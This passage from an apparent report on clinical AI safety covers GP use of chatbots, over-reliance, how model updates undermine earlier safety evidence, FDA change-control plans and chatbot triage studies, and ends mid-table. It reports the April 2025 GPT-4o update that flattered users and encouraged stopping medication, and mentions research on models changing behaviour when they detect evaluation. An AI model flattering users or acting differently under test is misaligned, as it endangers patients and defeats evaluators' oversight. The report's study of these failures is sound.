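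We can learn almost nothing from these numbers about how often AI harms patients. Many doctors use AI, but a patient can complain about it only if they know their doctor used it. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a survey in which 25% of UK GPs used generative AI in clinical work, up from 20% a year earlier. Among the users, 35% apparently used it to write documentation, 27% to suggest possible diagnoses and 24% for decisions on treatment or referral. That would mean about 7% of all GPs were using it to help with diagnosis. Yet 95% reported no professional training in it, and 85% said their employer had not encouraged its use.

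The GMC's guidance applies existing standards to AI tools. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and should discuss its uncertainties and limitations with patients. This is sensible, but a GP with no training in these tools may not know their limitations, and for many tools nobody has documented them.

Doctors' representatives are uneasy about doctors being held responsible for AI errors. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, points out that if an AI-drafted discharge summary omits a key detail, the clinician whose name is on it will be accountable. Nazem writes for the MDDUS, which defends doctors against complaints and claims and so has an interest in limiting their liability, but the description seems accurate. Pulse reported that GP leaders had voted for a motion that only a fully trained and experienced doctor can effectively challenge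 an AI. It also reported that one local health authority had told practices not to use AI without its approval, and that medical schools wanted to make AI part of their courses. These are early steps towards a norm, but they don't yet fit together, and GPs in one area may need permission for something that GPs elsewhere do routinely.

### Over-reliance on AI advice

In interviews for the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, doctors who used AI recognised its risks but felt confident in dealing with them.

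Experiments suggest that wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced doctors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Radiologists may be more careful in practice, when a patient's life depends on the answer, but they are also busier. Training may not solve the problem, since the AI-trained doctors in Sánchez's review made the same mistake.

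Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the patients they examined without AI. After AI became routine, the rate in examinations without it fell to 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop. In a randomised trial, using AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital might accept some loss of skill for a gain of that size, provided the tool never fails or gets worse after an update, but doctors who have lost the skill are also less likely to notice if it does.

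Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view first, treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence, and verify it when the two disagree. Sánchez acknowledges in the review that nobody has tested whether this approach improves patient outcomes.

### Which norms outlast a model

Anaesthetists' monitoring standards lasted for decades because they specified what to watch in the patient, and that stayed the same when a hospital bought a new machine. Norms for AI are more likely to last if they don't depend on a particular product.

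| Norm | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| Open the source the tool cites and check that it supports the answer | Still useful |
| Record the advice, and why the clinician accepted or refused it | Still useful, and allows a comparison of versions |
| Put the patient's medicines in the same message as the question | Possibly unnecessary, but costs little |
| "This model is weak at children's doses" | May be out of date |
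| "This model is reliable on chest X-rays" | May be out of date, and dangerous if so |

A good supervisor would tell a trainee the last two about a drug or a colleague. The trainee could rely on such a remark about a drug for an entire career, but a remark about a model that changes every three months may be wrong before the placement ends. False reassurance is the more serious error, because staff who believe a tool is reliable stop checking it and so cannot find out that it has changed.

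A department can still pass on what it knows about a particular model if it treats the knowledge as temporary. It could record the version, the date and the examples behind each warning, so that someone can try the same examples on the next version. In case review meetings, staff could spend less time on what the model got wrong and more on why nobody caught the error, since those reasons are more likely to apply to the next model too.

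Following the lasting norms takes time. In the GP survey, 71% said that generative AI reduced their workload. If a GP consults it 20 times a day and takes two minutes to check and record each answer, that adds 40 minutes, which could easily exceed the time saved. GPs will not do this for every routine letter, but it is more realistic to expect it for diagnoses, doses and referrals, where a wrong answer can injure someone.

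### Early rules that turn out to be wrong

Some might object that it is too soon to set norms for AI, because a profession that adopts a rule early may be stuck with it. What happened after CAST supports this worry. The trial covered people who had had a heart attack within the past two years. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guidelines then extended the warning against flecainide to a related drug, propafenone, and to all forms of structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle, without relevant data. Because of the warning, researchers excluded such patients from later trials, so they never collected the data that could have corrected it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, made the same criticism 37 years after the trial stopped.

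Missing data do not show that flecainide is safe for these patients. After a trial in which the drugs more than doubled the death rate, it was reasonable to be cautious about similar patients. But doctors came to treat this cautious guess as if it were as well supported as the trial's result.

The same could happen with AI. A hospital might ban chatbots from a task because a 2024 model did it badly, and its staff would gain no experience of later models that do it well. Medicine's regulators and suppliers seem more likely to make the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI tool is safe as long as a clinician checks its output. The GMC's guidance and many developers' licences both leave the final decision with the doctor, but the mammography experiment suggests that doctors often fail to catch the errors. This rule may be hard to change because it spares developers the blame and lets hospitals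 introduce tools without testing how well staff detect mistakes.

A quarter of GPs already use these tools without training, so waiting is not a good alternative. Guideline writers could instead list the model version and study behind each rule about AI, and set a date when the rule expires unless someone renews it. Doctors would lose a few good rules because nobody renewed them. That loss would not be justified for a heart drug, but for a tool that changes several times a year, an outdated rule is probably the greater danger.

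## What a model update does to earlier safety evidence

When a maker updates a clinical AI tool, the test results, incident reports and audits of the old version may no longer describe the one that patients and doctors are using. How much of this evidence still applies depends partly on what changed, and often only one of the organisations involved can see the change.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | Who can see it |
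|---|---|---|
| New model | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default | Everyone, if the maker announces it |
| Silent update | The maker retrains a model and keeps its name | The maker |
| New instructions or linked tools | A hospital rewords its summarising instructions or connects a drug database | Whoever made the change |
| Retirement of a version | A developer switches off the model that a hospital's tool runs on | The developer's customers, usually with notice |
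| Different patients, same model | A new disease fills the wards | The hospital |

A hospital's language-model tool may depend on three organisations. One trains the foundation model, another writes instructions for the model and sells the tool, and the hospital connects the tool to patients' records. Each can change its part without the others noticing. A company that builds on a foundation model can usually choose between a dated version and a name that always points to the latest version. If it chooses the second, its product changes whenever the developer releases an update.

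When a developer retires a model, its users have to switch even if they do not want to. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many users complained. Some had relied on it for emotional support. A company that supplies hospitals with a tool built on a retiring model has to switch by the developer's deadline, whether or not it has finished testing the replacement.

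A tool can also become less reliable without being changed. Andrew Wong and colleagues studied a sepsis warning system at 24 US hospitals in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, probably because COVID-19 produces many of the signs that the model associated with sepsis.

A new model can change what people use a chatbot for. Dai and colleagues report that forum posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Researchers would learn little about these users from evidence on people who asked an earlier model about recipes.

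Some AI systems can keep learning while in use, so they have no fixed version to test. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any such device, according to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. A week later, the company published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which described what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the existing signal that had limited flattery, since people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

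Users noticed the change within days. The complaints that Dai and colleagues collected included reports that the model had endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Some users also found it worse at quantitative tasks. Others provoked bad answers on purpose, so some screenshots didn't show what an ordinary user would have seen.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the favorable results, a decision it later called wrong.

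Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By OpenAI's dates, the update was in full use for three or four days, although Dai and colleagues say it was about a week.

This was very quick, but the fault was unusually easy to notice because it affected nearly everyone. The live comparison could not have revealed the fault, because it measured what users preferred, and they preferred flattery. Four days is also too short to see most of the harm, since someone who stopped an antipsychotic on the chatbot's advice might not have relapsed for weeks.

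### The same questions put to successive versions

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of two models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. These versions are now only of historical interest, but the study showed how much a model could change in three months while keeping the same name.

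More recent comparisons have used health questions. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations and marking criteria written by 262 physicians. For *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sonali Sharma and colleagues gave 500 medical questions to several companies' models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that included a medical disclaimer. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

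| Comparison | What it measured | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, GPT-4o and o3 | Overall score | 32% | 60% |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2022 and 2025 models | Answers with a disclaimer | 26.3% | 1.0% |
| CCDH, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Harmful answers | 43% | 53% |
| OpenAI, August and October GPT-5 | Answers that met its standards | 77% | 91% |

The improvement on HealthBench is too large to be due to chance, although OpenAI designed the test and graded the answers with one of its own models. The loss of disclaimers is just as clear, but it matters only if readers used to heed them. CCDH's result is the weakest. CCDH counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o, and if the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time. CCDH also tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

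A model can improve on one test and get worse on another. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in the original HealthBench results, but on a separate OpenAI test of questions about people, it gave invented answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier model o1.

The fall in flagged health errors that OpenAI reported in 2026, described earlier, is harder to interpret. It was measured in live conversations, so part of it could reflect a change in what people asked.

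An average can also hide new errors. Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 questions to an old version and its replacement.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

In an invented example, an update raises a clinical AI tool's accuracy from 90% to 94% on the same 1,000 questions, but 30 of the new version's 60 errors are on questions that the old version answered correctly. If staff had learned where the old version went wrong and stopped checking its other answers, half of the new version's errors would be among the answers they no longer check.

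In a 2019 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people learned when to trust an AI system's advice. Some updates made the system more accurate overall but introduced errors where it had been reliable, and people then performed worse with the system than they had before the update. The participants were online workers doing an artificial task, so the effect may be a different size in doctors. But a doctor who has used a tool for two years has had much longer to form habits about when to trust it.

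### How much old evidence carries over

Suppose a chatbot's old version had 30,000 monitored sessions without a particular harm, and its new version has had 300 such sessions. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 1% if only the new sessions are counted and about 0.01% if all of them are. For a tool with a million sessions a month, those bounds correspond to 10,000 and about 100 injuries a month.

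A compromise is to count each old session as a fraction of a new one. If that fraction is a, between 0 and 1, then

effective evidence = n_new + a × n_old

Researchers use a method called a power prior to borrow data from earlier clinical trials. If the rate of harm is p, the chance that all n_old old sessions are free of harm is (1 − p)^n_old. The method raises that chance to the power a, which has the same effect as replacing n_old with a × n_old sessions.

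| a | Effective sessions | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 15,300 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 30,300 | 0.01% |

The answer depends almost entirely on a, and the sessions provide very little basis for choosing it. Suppose the update raised the rate of harm to 0.2%, about 20 times the bound at a = 1. There would still be a 55% chance of seeing no harm in the first 300 sessions after the update. The record would then show no harm in either period, and a maker could easily take this as a reason to choose a high value of a.

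A fraction also poorly describes what people are usually unsure about. A developer may be 90% confident that an update left a failure mode unchanged. Setting a to 0.9 would give an upper bound of 0.011%, but the developer's belief also implies a 10% chance that the old sessions are irrelevant, in which case the right bound is 1%.

*Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, considers a similar problem in software for uses such as flying aircraft. Repairing one fault can introduce another, so a cautious assessor might have to treat the repaired program as new and count only its record since the repair. Littlewood and Strigini were also sceptical of evidence from earlier, similar products, because the assessor would first have to justify treating the products as similar.

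They also pointed out that a clean record proves little even if nobody changes the software. If all an assessor knows about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. By this reasoning, 30,000 clean sessions give about even odds that the next 30,000 will be clean.

It is even harder to justify placing a high value on earlier safety evidence when the tool is a language model. An engineer who repairs conventional software can often show that the change affects only one part of the program, but retraining a language model can change parameters throughout the model. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee how a few changes to GPT-4o that seemed useful would combine.

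A model's maker could use its own history to estimate how far earlier safety evidence still applies after an update. If it had run the same tests before and after 20 updates, and the rate of one failure had hardly changed, it would have some reason to expect the same of the next update. This assumes that the next update resembles the previous ones. OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o's personality in the year before its April 2025 update without a comparable outcry, so its record would have given little warning of the reaction to that one.

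### Which failures are likely to survive an update

It seems better to judge each failure mode separately than to choose one value of *a* for a whole tool. The order below is based mainly on reasoning, because few studies have followed particular clinical failures through several updates.

| Origin of the failure | Example | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Users and workflow | A busy doctor signs an AI-drafted letter without reading it | Probably still there |
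| The type of model | A language model loses track of a medicine mentioned early on | Likely to remain, at a different rate |
| One version | A retrained model flatters users | May disappear, and others may replace it |

Evidence about failures that come from users and workflow should carry over best, because the update does not change the people. In the mammography experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled radiologists who mistakenly believed an AI system had made them, so the result cannot depend on a particular model version. The effect could still change gradually, because as a tool becomes more accurate, doctors have less reason to check it and may miss a larger share of its remaining errors.

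Many failures are common to language models in general. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models tasks either in a single message or spread over several. The models performed 39% worse on average when the task was spread out. The tasks were not medical, and later models may do better, but every model tested had the problem. This suggests that the invented warfarin failure could also occur in other chatbots and later versions.

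Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a question from one test set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A hospital that changes supplier because of such a mistake may therefore find it in the new model too.

A failure can come partly from one version of a model and partly from a tendency that language models share. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update is an example. OpenAI traced the increase to particular changes in training, but language models in general tend to agree with their users, and restoring the previous version removed only the increase.

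Designers can limit how much an update affects. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc's software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol. If the protocol decides the treatment, an update to the language model cannot change the protocol, and earlier evidence about it still applies. The updated model could still misinterpret what a patient says, so the conversational system would need new tests. US health officials told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, which suggests that they do not count UpDoc's software as one.

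After an update, it is sensible to assume that the new version still has the old version's known failures until someone has tested for them. Such tests usually take little work because investigators already know what to look for. A clean record for the old version does not justify assuming that the new one will have a clean record too, because the update may have introduced failures that nobody knows to look for.

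### Updates that remove a fault for everyone

An update can also remove a known fault for every user at once, and drugs and implants have no comparable fix. Recalling a hip implant does not remove it from the people who already have one. The withdrawn drugs described earlier were first withdrawn a median of six years after the first report of harm, whereas OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day.

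The October 2025 update to GPT-5 is an example of a useful change. OpenAI had worked with mental health experts on how the model should respond to people in distress. In its tests of difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of answers that met its standards rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose both the standards and the conversations, so these figures don't estimate how often real users received a bad answer. But even a much smaller gain would affect a very large number of people.

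It is hard to justify a long testing delay for every update. Suppose a chatbot's fault injures 400 people a day and its maker has a correction ready. If the maker tests the correction for ten days first, the old fault will injure 4,000 more people. But the correction might introduce a new fault that injures 4,000 people a day. Without the tests, that fault would take ten days to notice and would injure 40,000 people. Testing is then worth the delay if the chance of such a fault is above 10% and the tests would catch it. The decision would be different if the original fault injured two people a year, or if the update only made the chatbot more cheerful.

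Returning to an earlier version is the safest kind of update, because the evidence about that version applies again in full. But this works only if the maker still offers that version and also restores its old instructions and linked tools.

### Fixed versions, change notes and repeated tests

A hospital or supplier can keep its safety evidence relevant by staying on a fixed, dated version of the model. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate this with their model suppliers, along with notice of changes. But that version keeps its faults, and its medical knowledge becomes outdated. It also can't be used indefinitely. In the marketplace data described earlier, versions stayed available for a median of 16 months, less than the time it takes to find some missed cancers.

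Public change notes cost much less to produce. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain known limitations. To make such notes useful to doctors, a maker could list the health tests it ran, how both versions scored, and examples of questions that the new version now gets wrong. Companies may be reluctant to publish those examples, although clinicians would probably find them the most useful part.

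Running the same tests after every update can detect changes that nobody announced. Since 2024, Innolitics has proposed that device companies repeat a standard test every night to detect when a cloud supplier changes a model without notice. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but the proposal makes sense because a company that depends on someone else's model has few other ways to notice such a change.

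Nightly tests would need a sensible threshold for investigation. If a company investigated every result that was significant at the usual 5% level, an unchanged model would cause about 18 false alarms a year. A cumulative chart like the ones hip registries use would produce fewer false alarms. The company would also need to ask each question several times, since the same model can answer the same question differently.

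The tests cost money to maintain. If the questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and scores will rise even if care does not improve. Doctors also have to revise the answers as medicine changes. Even a well-maintained set of questions covers only failures that someone has thought of. OpenAI had many tests when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, but none that checked for the sycophancy the update introduced.

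### Change control plans

A change control plan lets a device maker agree with the FDA on the tests for a change before making it. Covington notes that such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new hospitals, as long as the new version still finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of 400 positive scans. The retrained version finds 372, or 93%, so the company records the result and releases it. If the company also wanted the software to read children's X-rays, it would have to go back to the FDA, because the plan did not cover that use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the same division, in which minor changes within a plan are recorded internally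 and other changes need a focused review or a new submission.

Even in this simple case, 400 scans leave some uncertainty. The new version's 95% range runs from about 90% to 95%, which only just excludes a result below the limit. If the previous version found 96%, the company could also release a worse version without breaking its plan. A plan could prevent this by requiring each version to meet the fixed limit and do at least as well as the previous version.

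Generative tools fit these plans poorly. Hall Render points out that a plan specifies changes in advance, while generative tools may change in ways that are hard to specify. A device company can hardly describe an update that another company has not yet designed. The device company could still agree in advance how it would test any new foundation model and what result would stop it from switching. The FDA would then be approving tests for changes that nobody has described, so it would need much more confidence in the tests.

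### What the FDA asks about outside developers

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper identifies three sources of change in these devices: updates by the device's maker, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside foundation model developer. The agency is considering responses that range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

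A change is difficult to authorise in advance if the device maker does not control when it happens. The paper therefore asks how makers should detect and evaluate outside updates. Covington reports that it mentions contracts and technical controls. The FDA also suggests using a device's pre-release test results as a baseline. After an update, the maker would repeat the tests and compare the results.

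The proposed confidential files on foundation models could help if they included the "update notification commitments" quoted by Innolitics. But filing would be voluntary, and according to the paper itself, developers may have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers would still have to show that their products were safe, even when a foundation model's developer had supplied such a file (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A small device company could therefore be responsible for the effects of an update that it did not request and cannot examine.

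Existing quality rules also have a gap. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the rules require new checks when a released device's design changes, but a generative tool's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its ideas for controls after release. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves this question open and states that it is not guidance.

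The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. But when an outside developer updates the foundation model, two technology companies are involved: the device maker, which knows how doctors use the product, and the model's developer, which knows what changed.

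Business groups worry more about excessive control. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for requirements that rise gradually with risk, and warns that abrupt boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the boundary instead of the risk. Similarly, if large updates needed authorisation and small ones only a record, a company might divide a large update into several small ones. Before the paper appeared, the technology trade group CTA had argued that rules based on physical devices could undermine "rapid safety updates".

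Innolitics wants the FDA to accept less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests only one version, frozen months before the product goes on sale. That is a fair criticism of relying on such studies alone, but the saving to device companies is certain and the extra monitoring might not happen. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

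Someone also has to do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening." In comments on an earlier FDA request, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of resources, 24x7 reported.

Without predicting how foundation models will change, the FDA could require a device maker to run its device on a dated version of the model, secure notice before that version is retired, and repeat the agreed tests before switching. For urgent corrections, the maker could switch first and finish the tests within days. Foundation model developers might resist a long notice period because keeping old versions running is expensive, but the largest device makers could probably obtain one by contract. A small company may have to accept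 the developer's standard terms, and the FDA could help it by publishing how much notice, if any, each developer offers.

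## Testing and staged release before wide use

Researchers can test an AI model in ways that are impossible with a drug. If a model takes ten seconds to answer and researchers send it 50 questions at a time, they can collect 10,000 answers in just over half an hour. They can rerun a case or a saved conversation exactly, or change a single detail, such as the patient's sex or a friend's opinion. In a drug trial, researchers can't ask a volunteer to take an overdose or give a tablet to the same woman both pregnant and not pregnant, but they can invent such patients to test a model.

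### A test with 112 invented psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. GPT-5.4 wrote four cases of increasing urgency for each combination, 112 in total. A second run of GPT-5.4 checked the cases, and one of the psychiatrists then screened them all and rejected none.

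Fifty clinicians independently rated the urgency of the cases, and each case received five to eight ratings. Two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then turned each case into a message from the patient or a relative that contained every fact needed for the decision. The researchers sent the messages to 15 models, which had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each.

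| Correct level | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediately | 94.4% | – | 5.5% |

The models missed 23 of 415 emergencies, each time advising an assessment within 24–48 hours and rating their confidence as high. Their explanations often described the person as deteriorating badly, but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. This pattern may be useful because it indicates which emergencies a chatbot is likely to miss.

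The 5.5% figure has a 95% range of 1.8% to 15.9%. The range would be about 4% to 8% if the 415 answers were independent, but they came from only 28 emergency cases, and different models may well get the same cases wrong.

The researchers checked their result in ways that, for a drug, would each have required another trial. They sent the same messages twice more, and the answers hardly changed. When GPT-5.4 wrote the messages instead of Claude, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When the researchers removed the definitions of the four levels and just asked for advice, the models still recognised 96.2% of emergencies. In August 2026 they tried to fill gaps in their March data, but they could not repeat six of the trials because OpenRouter no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

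Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overestimate the urgency of other cases more. A chatbot that told everyone to go to hospital would miss no emergencies, but it would fill emergency departments with people who did not need emergency care, and users might stop believing it.

The messages were also unusually informative. Half were longer than 564 words, whereas someone in a crisis may type one line and leave out the most important fact. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether the models would prompt the user for it.

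### ChatGPT Health and four emergency cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the health feature of its chatbot, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the first independent safety evaluation, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and three doctors set the correct urgency of each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, producing 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example for lack of insurance.

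ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of answers about emergencies and was too cautious in 65% of answers about non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, says the tool handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But in one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

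In the tests that epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes, researchers changed one detail of a case at a time. When someone in the case played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high, enough to turn a 5% chance into about 38%. Race, gender and access to care had no significant effect. The researchers also found that alerts about a suicide helpline appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the user described a specific plan for self-harm.

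The 52% figure attracted the most attention, but it is based on only four cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the released data the figure represents 33 of 64 answers, given to 16 versions of each case. Two of the cases were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of the 32 asthma answers and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis answers. The figure leaves out the strokes and allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled well, and 16 versions of one case provide much less information than 16 different patients would.

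Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original 60 cases to six other models. They varied the wording of the cases and whether the model had to choose a letter from A to D or could answer freely. The table gives the results for the same four emergencies.

| Wording | Form of answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free | 50% |
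| Patient's own style | Letter | 21% |

The free answers were less alarming than the 50% figure makes them look. For one ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scale had no level for "today", so the two AI models that graded the answers often placed this advice at 24–48 hours. A doctor who reviewed two of the free answers, one on ketoacidosis and one on asthma, agreed with the 24–48 hour level and considered both answers safe.

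Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In the same paper, three models chose emergency care for a different asthma case in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when they could write freely. The same model could therefore have passed or failed depending on which format a test used.

None of this proves that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models. But the 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. The doctor who reviewed the answers did not agree that the asthma cases needed an emergency department. The findings about played-down symptoms and suicide alerts also come from a small set of cases, but they seem more useful because anyone can test the same conditions on a later version.

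A model may also behave differently in a test than with a real patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour.

### People using a chatbot

Even a perfect test of a model on its own would not measure how well people do when they use it. In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that the models did well on their own, but members of the public who used them did not.

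A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the facts, but only 60% of users mention the crucial fact, and 80% of those who receive the right advice follow it. If nobody reaches the right decision by luck, about 46% of users do the right thing. A perfect model would raise this only to 48%. If the original model asked better questions, so that 90% of users mentioned the crucial fact, the share would rise to 68%. A test that supplies every fact in the first message cannot detect that improvement.

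*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the Bean and ChatGPT Health studies, argues that the decisive test for these tools is real-world triage, where clinicians still do better.

### Silent trials and limited release

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list silent trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts as ways to finish testing a product before broad release. In a silent trial, which the radiologists' guidance calls shadow mode, clinicians cannot see the tool's output.

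Suppose patients send typed questions to an advice service run by nurses. For three months, the service also passes each opening message to a chatbot and stores the reply without showing it to anyone. Reviewers later compare the chatbot's advice with the nurse's and with what happened to the patient. If the messages include 200 emergencies and the chatbot misses 12, its miss rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%.

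These messages contain the spelling mistakes, missing facts and odd worries that invented cases tend to lack. But the reviewers can judge only the chatbot's first reply, because the patient's next message responds to the nurse. They also need a rule for when to tell staff what the chatbot said. If it recognises a heart attack that the nurse has missed, someone should find out that day rather than three months later.

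In the next stage, a health service could release the tool to randomly chosen clinics first and compare their results with those of clinics that do not yet have it. Randomising whole clinics is usually better than randomising patients, because a doctor who learns something from the tool may apply it to patients in the comparison group too. Suppose doctors normally miss a certain diagnosis in 1% of patients, and over-reliance on the tool raises this to 1.5%. The trial would need about 8,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and more if clinics differ widely.

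| Stage | Harms it can reveal | Harms it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | Wrong answers in situations that someone thought to test | Misunderstandings between the tool and its users |
| Silent trial | Errors with real patients' information, floods of false alarms, technical faults | Any harm that depends on people seeing the output |
| Limited release with a comparison group | Misread advice, over-reliance, unnecessary tests | Rare harms and slow ones |
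| Wide use with long follow-up | Rare harms, delayed diagnoses, loss of skill, dependence | Harms that nobody measures |

A limited release can reveal slow harms only if researchers plan for them. Doctors may lose a skill over months, as the colonoscopy study suggested, so a hospital could switch the tool off for a day every few months and measure how well they do without it. Dependence on a chatbot may not show in any single conversation, so researchers would have to ask users and non-users about their sleep, friendships and symptoms over a year or more.

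Harm from delayed diagnosis takes even longer to detect. Suppose half the clinics get a tool in January and the rest in July. Even after all the clinics have the tool, researchers can follow everyone who attended between January and July for another two years and count the cancers found late in each group. By then, clinics may have stopped using that version.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a staged release of Nolla Health's AI, which writes new prescriptions only from a short list of topical acne treatments. Bruce (2026) describes three stages of review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after the AI makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

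The rule of three shows roughly what these stages can establish. Suppose the physician finds nothing wrong with any of the prescriptions.

| Patients without a problem | 95% upper bound on the rate | Bad prescriptions per 10,000 patients at that rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 problem would have appeared |
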